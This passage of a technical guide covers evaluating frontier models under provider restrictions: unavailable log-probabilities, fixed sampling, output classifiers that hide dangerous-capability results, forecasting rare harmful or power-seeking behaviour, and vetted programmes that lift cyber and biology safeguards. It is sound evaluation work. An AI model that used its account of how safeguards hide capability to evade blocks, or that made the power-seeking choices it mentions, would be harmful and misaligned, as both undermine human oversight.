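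OpenAI does not allow requests for log-probabilities while reasoning is on, which rules them out for GPT-6 Astra because it always reasons. According to OpenAI, reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6.1 Sol either, but it can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The rule therefore allows requests for log-probabilities from those three models only with reasoning off, when they may be much weaker on hard problems than in the mode a capability test is meant to measure.

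Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes an option on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, that returned the log-probability of each output token and of up to 20 alternatives. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, reported that the option worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this was intended. The reply did not mention Gemini 4, so testers of that model should send a trial request before designing a test around the option.

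The change could also interrupt a test. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user wrote that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day, then began to return errors. Another user wrote that the option had just stopped working on Gemini 2.5 as well.

Anthropic's public interface has historically not offered log-probabilities for Claude. Researchers have sometimes recovered hidden probabilities through other request parameters, and providers then restricted those parameters.

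### Why the final answer looks certain after long reasoning

If OpenAI returned log-probabilities for Astra's final answers, they would reveal less than the four-option example suggests. A reasoning model first writes a chain of reasoning *r* and then an answer *a*, so its overall probability of giving that answer to question *q* is

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

where the sum runs over all the chains it might write. The log-probability of the final letter describes only P(a | q, r), for the one chain that the model happened to write. Suppose 60% of a model's chains conclude that the answer is B and 40% conclude that it is C. After either kind, the model may be 99.99% sure of its letter, because the chain has just stated the conclusion. The real uncertainty is about which chain it will write.

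Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not a dedicated reasoning model but wrote out its steps before answering. Bahuguna asked it 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. On 69 questions set aside for a final check, answers that disagreed with the model's most common answer still had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats over the next option, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. The model typically gave almost all the probability to whichever answer it chose, even when its answers to the same question differed.

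Across all questions, 82% of correct answers and 76% of wrong ones had margins above 10 nats. But Bahuguna found no detectable difference in margin between right and wrong answers to the same question. A high margin was therefore slight evidence that the question was easy for the model, but it didn't help in choosing between the model's conflicting answers.

Reasoning models often settle on an answer long before they stop writing. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined five of them and found that 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens came after their provisional answer first matched the final one. By the time the model writes its final answer, its conclusion has already been in its context for a while. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows how this affects log-probabilities in a model that works with images and text. The researchers asked it to answer, reason further and answer again,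 with its earlier work still in its context. After one round, the log-probability of its answer rose close to zero, which means near certainty.

A high log-probability on the final answer can even be a sign that the answer is wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. In a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right, the 8-billion-parameter model's answer log-probability counted in favour of correctness with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. The sign did not change in the 32-billion-parameter model, so the reversal is not a general rule, but it is a good reason to check what a log-probability means for each model and mode before using it as a measure of confidence.

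### Repeated sampling

The main substitute for log-probabilities is to ask the same question many times, in separate conversations, and count how often each answer appears. This also deals with long reasoning, because the model generates a new chain of reasoning in each run, so the counts reflect the whole sum in the formula above. The estimate applies to the temperature the provider uses.

If an answer appears in a share *p* of *n* runs, the standard error of the estimate is

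√(p(1 − p) / n)

Model 1 chooses C 44% of the time, so the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 1 point with 2,500. Twenty runs are enough to distinguish Model 1 from Model 2, because Model 1 will almost certainly answer C several times and Model 2 probably never will. Model 1 also slightly prefers A to C, but it would take about 8,600 runs for that two-point gap to exceed the usual margin of error, whereas one reply with log-probabilities would have shown it.

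Repeated runs can also recover some of the early signs that a single attempt hides. Researchers often report *pass-at-k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task in *s* of *n* runs, the standard estimate, which Schaeffer and colleagues used in their 2025 work, is

pass-at-k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. A model that succeeds in 2 of 20 runs has a 10% success rate on one attempt and an estimated 45% chance of at least one success in five. A tester who ran the task once would most likely have recorded a plain failure.

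#### Rare events

For a behaviour with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

A tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100 runs, and about 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000. If the behaviour never appears in 30,000 runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

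Measuring the rate of a rare event takes many more runs than finding one example. If the event has probability p, the standard error after n runs, as a fraction of the rate, is about 1/√(np). With 3/p runs it is 58%. Getting it down to 10% takes about 100/p runs, which is a million runs if the event happens once in 10,000.

Reasoning makes each run expensive. If a model uses 5,000 tokens per answer, 30,000 runs use 150 million tokens. Bahuguna tried to repeat the science test on three reasoning models through hosted services but could not do it on a small budget. One model was unavailable, and another gave no answers at token limits of either 2,048 or 4,096. Testers who lower the token limit to save money can therefore end up with no answers.

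### When blocks remove the outputs being counted

These formulas assume that the tester sees every output. An output classifier breaks that assumption in the worst possible way if it targets the behaviour that the tester is counting. If the classifier stops a share β of the outputs that show the behaviour, the visible rate is

p × (1 − β)

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 100 of 100,000 runs, and the classifier blocks 95 of those along with 105 harmless answers. The tester sees 5 dangerous answers and 200 blocks, and estimates a rate of 0.005%, when the true rate is 0.1%. Leaving the blocked runs out of the total barely changes the estimate. Ten times as many runs would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 20 times too low.

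The tester can give bounds, as for any test with missing answers. Between 5 and 205 of the outputs were dangerous, so the observed share is between 0.005% and 0.205%. The same method applies when no dangerous output is seen. If 30,000 runs show no dangerous outputs and no blocks, the limit of 1 in 10,000 still holds. If 40 of those runs were blocked, the limit rises to about 1 in 580, because all 40 could have been dangerous.

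Testers who make claims about the underlying model should report the number of blocked responses with every rare-event estimate, because even a block rate of 0.1% can be many times larger than the rate they are measuring.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A provider may receive billions of requests, far more than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict how a model will behave across more requests than were tested. Most of them worked at Anthropic and had access to its models' output probabilities.

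They gave each prompt an *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Even when every prompt in a small test fails, some come closer to succeeding than others, and most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The method predicts how high the maximum will rise as the number of prompts grows. It converts each probability *p* to a score

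ψ = −log(−log p)

and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

Here ψ(n) is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* are the fitted constants. On this line, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. For example, if the best prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of working and the best in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, −log *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third twice more, the best prompt in 100,000 will have a chance of about 1.7%.

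Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, tended to be less accurate and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for theirs. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release a model too soon.

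Log-probabilities made this practical. The researchers could calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence in one pass through the model, even if that chance was one in a million. But this covers only one wording, and the model could give the same instructions in many others. They therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 answers to each prompt, or 500 where successes were very rare, and searching the answers for key terms. With 10,000 prompts, that takes at least a million answers. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would pass 50%.

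An outside tester could copy the sampling version, but on dangerous chemistry the provider's filters would remove the successes, and the provider might suspend the account. The method is more practical for behaviour that the filters do not target. Jones and colleagues also used it to predict how often different system prompts would lead a model to make power-seeking choices in multiple-choice scenarios. Their predictions of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

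The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. An attacker who studies the model's replies and adapts would break this assumption. The line depends on just ten prompts, and the researchers checked it only up to deployments a thousand times as large as the test. For a reasoning model, one pass would not give the full probability of a harmful sentence, because the calculation would have to cover every chain of reasoning that might lead to it.

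### Agreement, stated confidence and stand-ins

Testers can judge how far to trust an individual answer by how much repeated runs agree. Althoubi measured how well this agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. With eight runs per question and reasoning on, agreement scored 0.92 and 0.94 for the two Qwen3 models on a mathematics test, and 0.81 and 0.83 on four other benchmarks. It was the best single signal of the twelve in the study.

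Agreement can still be misleading, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Althoubi found that reasoning makes this more likely. On the mathematics test, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched from 38% to 51% in the smaller model. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across tests and model sizes. On Bahuguna's harder science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time even when at least three-quarters of its runs agreed. Repeated sampling measures consistency, so measuring accuracy still requires an answer key.

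Asking the model how confident it is costs much less. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared this *stated confidence* with log-probabilities. Four models without reasoning answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Log-probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. On one benchmark, one model said it was 100% confident more than 98% of the time, so its ratings gave almost no basis for comparing its answers.

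In Kumaran's experiments, stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. An evaluator can therefore use stated confidence to study when a model will abstain, or to check whether the confidence users see is justified. It is a poor replacement for log-probabilities for measuring capability, at least in models that do not reason before answering.

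Log-probabilities lost their advantage with reasoning models. Kumaran could compare them with stated confidence in seven combinations of model and benchmark, and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in four. This fits the evidence that the final token's log-probability reveals little after a long chain of reasoning. The reasoning models showed the same tendency to stand by an answer, so their stated confidence was still not a reliable guide to correctness.

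The last substitute is an open-weight stand-in, a model whose weights the tester can download and use to calculate every probability. It works well for checking a method, such as how closely 50 repeated runs match the true probabilities, but its numbers are much less reliable as estimates for a closed model. Althoubi fitted a confidence formula to one family of open models and applied it to another. The formula usually still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.86 in five of six pairings. But the calibration error on answers from the Olmo models was 34 points with a formula fitted to Google's Gemma models, compared with 10 for one fitted to Olmo itself. A cut-off such as "trust answers above 90%" could be badly wrong for Claude or GPT even if it worked perfectly on the stand-in. The tester should set any cut-off from repeated runs of the closed model, on questions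 with known answers.

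## Measuring with fixed sampling settings

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary at one level of randomness. Testers used to choose that level, and many older test protocols specify it, but the provider fixes it on most current frontier models.

### What temperature and top-p do

Suppose an agent is choosing the first word of its next command, and only four words are plausible. The first row of the table gives invented probabilities for these words at temperature 1, and the other rows show how different settings change them.

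| Setting | "open" | "search" | "test" | "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| Temperature 2 | 38% | 29% | 21% | 12% |
| Temperature 1, top_p 0.75 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |

Halving the temperature squares every probability before the software rescales them to add up to 100%, which favours the most likely word. AWS's *Request and Response* explains that with top_p, the software adds up the tokens' probabilities, starting with the most likely, and discards the rest once the total reaches top_p. Here "open" and "search" together reach 80%, so the software discards the other two words. Top_k keeps a fixed number of tokens, whatever their probabilities.

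Small differences at each token add up over a long answer. Suppose that at each of 1,000 tokens the model assigns a 99% probability to its first choice and 1% to one alternative. At temperature 1, a run has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, chance of taking the first choice every time. At temperature 0.5, the first choice's probability rises to 99.99% at each token, and the chance of taking it every time rises to about 90%. Most runs will therefore be identical at temperature 0.5, whereas runs at temperature 1 will almost always differ.

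### What current models accept

| Model | Temperature and top_p |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 | Default values only |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can cause an error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Adjustable |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not accepted |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Accepted only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3 | Adjustable, but Google advises against it |
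| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Accepted but ignored |

The Claude rule began with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. A request with any other value returns a 400 error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). On Amazon's cloud, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lets a request to Fable 5.1 set either a temperature of 1.0 or a top_p of 0.99, but not both, and no top_k. Anthropic also removed the three settings from its Python library in August, so an old test script may need changes even for a model that still accepts them. On Sonnet 4.6, changing the settings may produce text without the hidden watermark that Anthropic normally adds, so a tester who compares two temperatures may also be comparing text with and without a watermark.

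OpenAI's older models followed a similar pattern. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows GPT-5.2 accepting temperature and top_p only with reasoning off.

Google's newer models are the easiest to mismeasure. Schmalbach, in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature*, reports that requests with sampling settings are still valid, but the settings have no effect. EvoLink, an AI vendor, quotes Google as planning to return errors for such requests in future generations. It points out that developers are most likely to misunderstand their own systems now, while every request still succeeds. The rules can also differ between a provider's products. In *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio*, the developer Manuel_Cojulun found the temperature locked in Google's web tool but still adjustable through the API.

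The reseller OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface, ignores sampling settings for Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error (OpenRouter, 2026). A tester who set the temperature to 0 would then log a setting that the model never used.

A short experiment shows whether the temperature setting affects a model's output. The tester asks the model to pick a random word from a list, ten times at the default temperature and ten times at temperature 0. If the most common word has a 40% chance at the default, ten identical answers would occur by luck only about once in 10,000 tries. Ten identical answers at temperature 0 therefore mean the setting works, while a mixture much like the default one means it probably does not.

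### What testers lose

The first thing testers lose is the ability to produce near-identical runs, which are useful for exact comparisons. A tester who changes one sentence of a prompt wants to know which answers the change affected. At temperature 0, most of the unaffected answers stay the same, but at temperature 1, many answers would have changed even without the edit.

Temperature 0 never made runs perfectly repeatable, though. Google's *Content generation parameters* describes output at temperature 0 as mostly deterministic, with a small amount of variation. Setting a *seed*, a number that starts the random draw from the same point each time, does not guarantee identical output either. Anthropic has said that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical answers, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026).

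Rounding is one reason a model can give different outputs to the same prompt under fixed sampling settings. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem, and the order of its additions can depend on how many other customers' requests it is processing. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes after that token may then differ.

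Second, the tester loses control over how much the model's answers vary. Suppose a task has a tempting wrong approach, which the model chooses 99% of the time, and a right one, which it chooses 1% of the time at temperature 1. If the choice depends on a single token and the right approach always works, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63% at temperature 1, 99% at 1.5 and only 1% at 0.5. In practice a high temperature also causes mistakes elsewhere in the answer, so raising it doesn't always help, and with fixed settings the tester can't search for the best value. The tester can partly make up for this by asking the model for several different approaches and then running each one separately. This changes the prompt, so the report has to describe it.

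Third, testers can no longer repeat some older protocols. If earlier models were tested at temperature 0, a tester cannot run Fable 5.2 that way. The best remedy is to rerun an older model at its default temperature. For example, suppose Sonnet 4.6 scored 58% at temperature 0 and now scores 61% at the default, while a new model scores 66%. The fair estimate of the improvement is 5 points, not the 8 points given by comparison with the old score.

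This works only while the older model is available. Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, though researchers can apply for continued access. In September Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, so a new research group may be unable to repeat even a recent study.

### How temperature affects scores

Changing the temperature can greatly raise or lower a model's score on a single question. In the four-option example, Model 1 gave a 46% probability to the wrong answer A and 44% to the correct answer C. At temperature 0 it would always answer A and score zero, while at temperature 1 it would be right 44% of the time. If A had been correct, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 would have raised its score from 46% to 100%. Over a whole test these gains and losses partly cancel, so the average may hardly change even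 when many individual results do.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature of these reasoning models at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. A model that always picks the most likely next token can repeat the same failed step indefinitely, while some randomness gives it a chance to try something else. Testers who set the temperature to zero to make their results repeatable may therefore have underestimated Gemini 3. Google doesn't say how large the effect is, but rerunning a sample of the tests at 1.0 would show how much the results change.

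### Two sources of error

A score varies because the questions are a sample of those the tester could have asked, and because the model may answer the same question differently each time.

Suppose a model takes 200 questions once and gets 60% right. The standard error, which covers both sources, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

To see how much of this repeated runs can remove, suppose the model always gets 90 of the questions right, always gets 50 wrong, and gets the other 60 right half the time. With *N* questions and *R* runs of each, the standard error is

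√[(V + W / R) / N]

*p* is the model's chance of success on a question. *V* is the variance of *p* across questions, here 0.165, and *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.075. Repeating each question reduces only the term containing *W*.

| Test | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 run | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 questions, 4 runs | 800 | 3.0 points |
| 200 questions, 20 runs | 4,000 | 2.9 points |
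| 800 questions, 1 run | 800 | 1.7 points |

Repeating the same 200 questions can never bring the error below 2.9 points. For a claim about a general skill, such as graduate-level chemistry, it is much better to spend the budget on new questions.

A tester can estimate *W* by running the test twice and halving the share of questions whose result changes. In the example, about 30 of the 200 results would change, or 15%, which gives a *W* of about 0.075.

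Repeats help much more when comparing two prompts or two models on the same questions, if the conclusion is only about those questions, because the choice of questions then adds no error. In the example, run-to-run randomness gives a single run an error of 1.9 points and the difference between two runs an error of 2.7, so a 4-point improvement from a new prompt could easily be luck. With ten runs of each prompt, the error in the difference falls to 0.9 points and a 4-point improvement is convincing. Temperature 0 would have removed most of this randomness without the extra runs, so such comparisons need several times as many runs when the temperature can't be changed.

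Repeated runs at temperature 0 can also make a result look more precise than it is. If a model scores close to 60% on the same 200 questions in all five runs, the tester might report a standard error of a few tenths of a point. The standard error for a claim about the wider subject is still about 3.5 points, because repeating the same questions gives almost no new information.

Neither term covers a bad prompt, leaked questions or blocked items, and the bounds for blocked items belong next to the standard error.

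### Success within several attempts

If a model's chance *p* of solving a task in one attempt is known, and the attempts are independent, pass-at-k (the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts) is simply

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so a persistent user may well reach a capability that a single run usually misses. For example, someone who wants a working exploit can run the model ten times, try each result and keep one that works.

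The formula applies to each task separately, so putting a test's average score into it can give a badly wrong result. An average of 10% on 100 tasks might mean that the model has a 10% chance on every task, in which case it would solve about 65 of them within ten attempts. It might also mean that the model always solves ten tasks and never solves the rest, in which case it would solve only those ten. A few repeats of the test are enough to distinguish these cases, which a single run can't do. When no attempt succeeds, the rare-event formulas in the previous section show what success rate remains possible.

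Success within *k* attempts matters most when the user can recognise a success. A patient who asks for medical advice ten times may have no way to tell which answers are right, so the chance that every answer is right, pᵏ, is more relevant. A model that is right 90% of the time is right ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Safety evaluators should therefore report success within several attempts for tasks with a checkable result, along with the single-attempt rate. They should also state *k*, since almost any nonzero single-attempt rate produces a high success rate if *k* is large enough.

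### Reasoning effort as a test setting

*Reasoning effort* has largely replaced temperature as the setting that testers can adjust. Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026) explains that temperature controls how random the next word is, while effort controls how long the model's hidden reasoning may run. Adjusting effort can therefore change how capable the model appears, but it cannot make runs repeatable.

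OpenAI offered six effort levels for GPT-5.6, from `none` to `max`, with `medium` as the default. A separate "pro mode" does additional work before it returns one answer, and customers can combine it with any effort level. A label such as "GPT-5.6 at high effort" is incomplete unless it also includes the mode.

Default effort levels differ between models, even from the same company. Anthropic sets Opus 5.5 to `medium` and Fable 5.2 to `high`. A tester who leaves the setting blank for both gives Fable 5.2 an advantage, and the replies contain no sign of it. The same level may also mean different amounts of work in different models. OpenAI advised customers moving to GPT-5.6 to test their old effort level and the one below it, because the new model could often do as well or better with fewer tokens.

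Higher effort can change how a model works as well as how long it works. Anthropic observed that at higher effort levels, such as `xhigh` and `max`, Fable 5.2 started subagents to review its own work in an agentic coding product, which Fable 5.1 did not do on the same tasks. A prompt's effect can also depend on the effort level. Fable 5.1 usually obeyed a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests the line did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at `medium` or above. If a tester used that line on both models, Fable 5.2 could score higher just because it reasoned and Fable 5.1 did not.

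Neither company gives customers a standard figure for the gain from higher effort, and both tell them to measure it on their own tasks. To support a capability claim, the tester should run the model at `max`, which Anthropic recommends for capability-critical work on Opus 5, and at one or more lower levels. If the score is still rising at the highest level, the model might do better with more reasoning. If it has levelled off, the failures are less likely to be due to too little reasoning.

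Picking the best of several effort levels after seeing the results makes a score too high. In the example with 200 questions, if five levels were equally good, the best of five single runs would come out about 2 points above the true score by luck. The tester should choose the level on one set of questions and report the score on another.

A fair comparison also has to keep the rest of the set-up constant. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15%, which could easily exceed the difference between two models. Token limits need adjusting between Claude models, because Fable 5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than models before Opus 4.7. A 64,000-token limit on Fable 5 allows about as much text as a 49,000-token limit on those older models.

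The report should give the effort level and mode, the token limit, the full prompt, the number of runs per question and the rule for combining them. It should also list the sampling settings sent and whether they took effect. The number of reasoning tokens, which Anthropic's API has reported separately since May 2026, helps check the effort setting. If "low" and "high" runs used the same number, the setting may never have reached the model. For example, OpenRouter ignored its main effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026.

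### Whether fixed settings are better for testing

There is a good case for fixed settings. If every Fable 5.2 customer gets the same temperature, two laboratories' results can't differ because one tested at 0 and the other at 0.7. Other customers can't change the temperature either, so the test matches what they receive. Google's advice on Gemini 3 also suggests that the old habit of testing at temperature 0 could make a reasoning model look worse than it was.

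For comparing products, these advantages probably outweigh the losses. They are weaker across providers, because the default temperature may differ between companies and reasoning effort still varies unless the tester sets it. They also do little to help estimate what the underlying model can do, since someone who stole the weights could choose any temperature and keep the best of thousands of attempts.

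Even so, fixed sampling is a smaller obstacle than blocks or hidden reasoning. Repeated runs recover much of what a tester needs, at extra cost, and they measure the model at the setting its provider tuned it for. The exceptions are old results that nobody can reproduce because the model is no longer available, and solutions that are too rare to find except at a higher temperature.

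## Getting access with fewer safeguards, or using substitute tasks

Extra runs largely make up for fixed sampling settings, but they cannot recover an answer that a classifier always blocks. A tester who needs that answer can ask the provider to lift some safeguards. If the provider refuses, the tester can measure performance on a related task that the safeguards don't affect.

### What lifting the classifiers reveals

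Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so Anthropic's system card for them shows how much classifiers can hide. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off and compared the results with those of Opus 4.8, the model Fable 5 falls back to.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
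| ExploitBench: average number of milestones reached, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets in which the model caused at least a memory-safety crash | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced in one try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

In the Firefox test, each model had five attempts at each of 50 groups of known crashes. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for each stage between a first crash and full control.

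Anthropic published no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. It concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on these tasks, because the classifiers fired consistently and Opus 4.8 took over. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 of the 300 permitted turns. An outside tester using Fable 5 with its fallback would therefore have seen roughly the scores in the right-hand column. That tester would have underestimated the underlying model's success rate by a factor of ten on the Firefox test, but the error on CyberGym would have been less than six percentage points, so no standard correction could turn one column into the other.

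The match with Opus 4.8 is inferred rather than measured. In a typical ExploitBench run, Fable 5 would have done the first 27 turns, which might give Opus 4.8 a better start than it would have had alone.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is more informative because Anthropic ran it on all three. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. About 21% of Fable 5's runs fell back to Opus 4.8. If those runs had been typical of the test, the fallback would have cost Fable 5 about

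0.209 × (88.0 − 82.7) = 1.1 percentage points

The actual loss was 3.7 points. Chance could explain the difference, since each score comes from a few hundred attempts. But the classifiers may also have fired on the tasks where Mythos 5 has its largest lead, or switching models partway through may have lowered the score. In either case, multiplying the fallback rate by the average gap between the models would underestimate the loss.

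Testers do not need special access to measure skills that rarely trigger the classifiers, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 perform almost identically on them. The two scored 95.5% and 95% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary programming, and both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use.

### Exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is the main way for security professionals to avoid its cyber blocks. It is free and anyone with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply, but in July 2026 it covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In the system card, Anthropic directs people whose work could serve either attack or defence to Opus 4.8 through this programme. A verified tester therefore gets fewer blocks on a weaker model, but still cannot measure what Fable 5's underlying model can do.

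That requires access to Mythos. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners, starting with members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 as also available only through trusted-access programmes.

By default, verified participants may use the exemption only for their own organisation's security work, and they must apply separately for external use. Anthropic does not offer the programme's Specialized Access tier through third-party platforms. Some blocks stay in place for everyone. According to Cycode, a software security company in the programme, these cover work with little defensive value, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. A test that includes such tasks will still have gaps.

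Access for biology is narrower. In August 2026, Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models for now. It was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs describes Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only. Scientists with one of the company's rare disease grants may also qualify for exemptions if their projects trigger the biology classifiers. These programmes are for people doing biology, so a group that wants to measure how dangerous a model is in biology does not obviously fit any of them.

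Government evaluators can get further. UK AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 on three *cyber ranges*, practice networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. The model completed one range, a simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. It failed to complete a similar network with basic defences, which no other model UK AISI had tried had completed, and a simulated industrial control system. UK AISI noted that higher token limits would probably have improved performance, so even with this access the results give only a lower bound on what the model can do. The early versions may also have differed from the one Anthropic released.

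An exemption from classifiers restores only the blocked answers. The model itself may still refuse tasks, and evaluators cannot access its reasoning, log-probabilities or sampling settings.

### OpenAI's vetted-user programme

In February, OpenAI set up a scheme that gives security professionals fewer restrictions once they verify their identity (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI divided it into two tiers in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates on frontier models.

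Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity, and secure the account with a physical security key. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for approved businesses and covers work such as exploit development and penetration testing. Both tiers are for systems the user owns or has permission to test, and OpenAI forbids extending access to customers or other outsiders. A tester who attacks practice targets on their own computers could meet these terms, though OpenAI also considers how much an applicant can improve security more broadly.

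The tiers affect different models. Under the terms in force in late November 2026, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red. A tester with Blue access who compared GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol would therefore run the older model with light safeguards and the newer one with full safeguards, and could easily mistake the effect of the safeguards for weaker security skills in the newer model.

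Approval takes effect only once the customer switches Daybreak on for the project and, for newer models, names the tier in each request. If an approved tester leaves the tier out of a request to GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies the standard safeguards.

OpenAI has published one set of figures that separates the layers of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits, that each model completed:

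| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

At the time, Daybreak Blue removed the system-level filters from Sol, but this recovered only half a percentage point. Nearly all the remaining failures were model refusals. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, GPT-5.5's filter had seemed to matter far more than the model's own refusals, but a filter that acts first can hide refusals the model would have made. A tester who gets an exemption should therefore recount model refusals before treating the new score as a measure of ability.

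OpenAI chose these requests because they are highly sensitive, so the figures do not mean that Daybreak Blue is useless for ordinary defensive work. They also measure willingness rather than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber's scores cannot substitute for Sol's, because OpenAI trained it further on security tasks and it differs from Sol in skill, not just in how often it refuses. It beat Sol on one test of turning known flaws into exploits and on one of finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on ExploitBench with the standard 300 turns and on a second flaw-finding test, where OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports.

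OpenAI has a separate route for biology, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lets select institutions with service agreements use a less restricted service. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

### Helpful-only models

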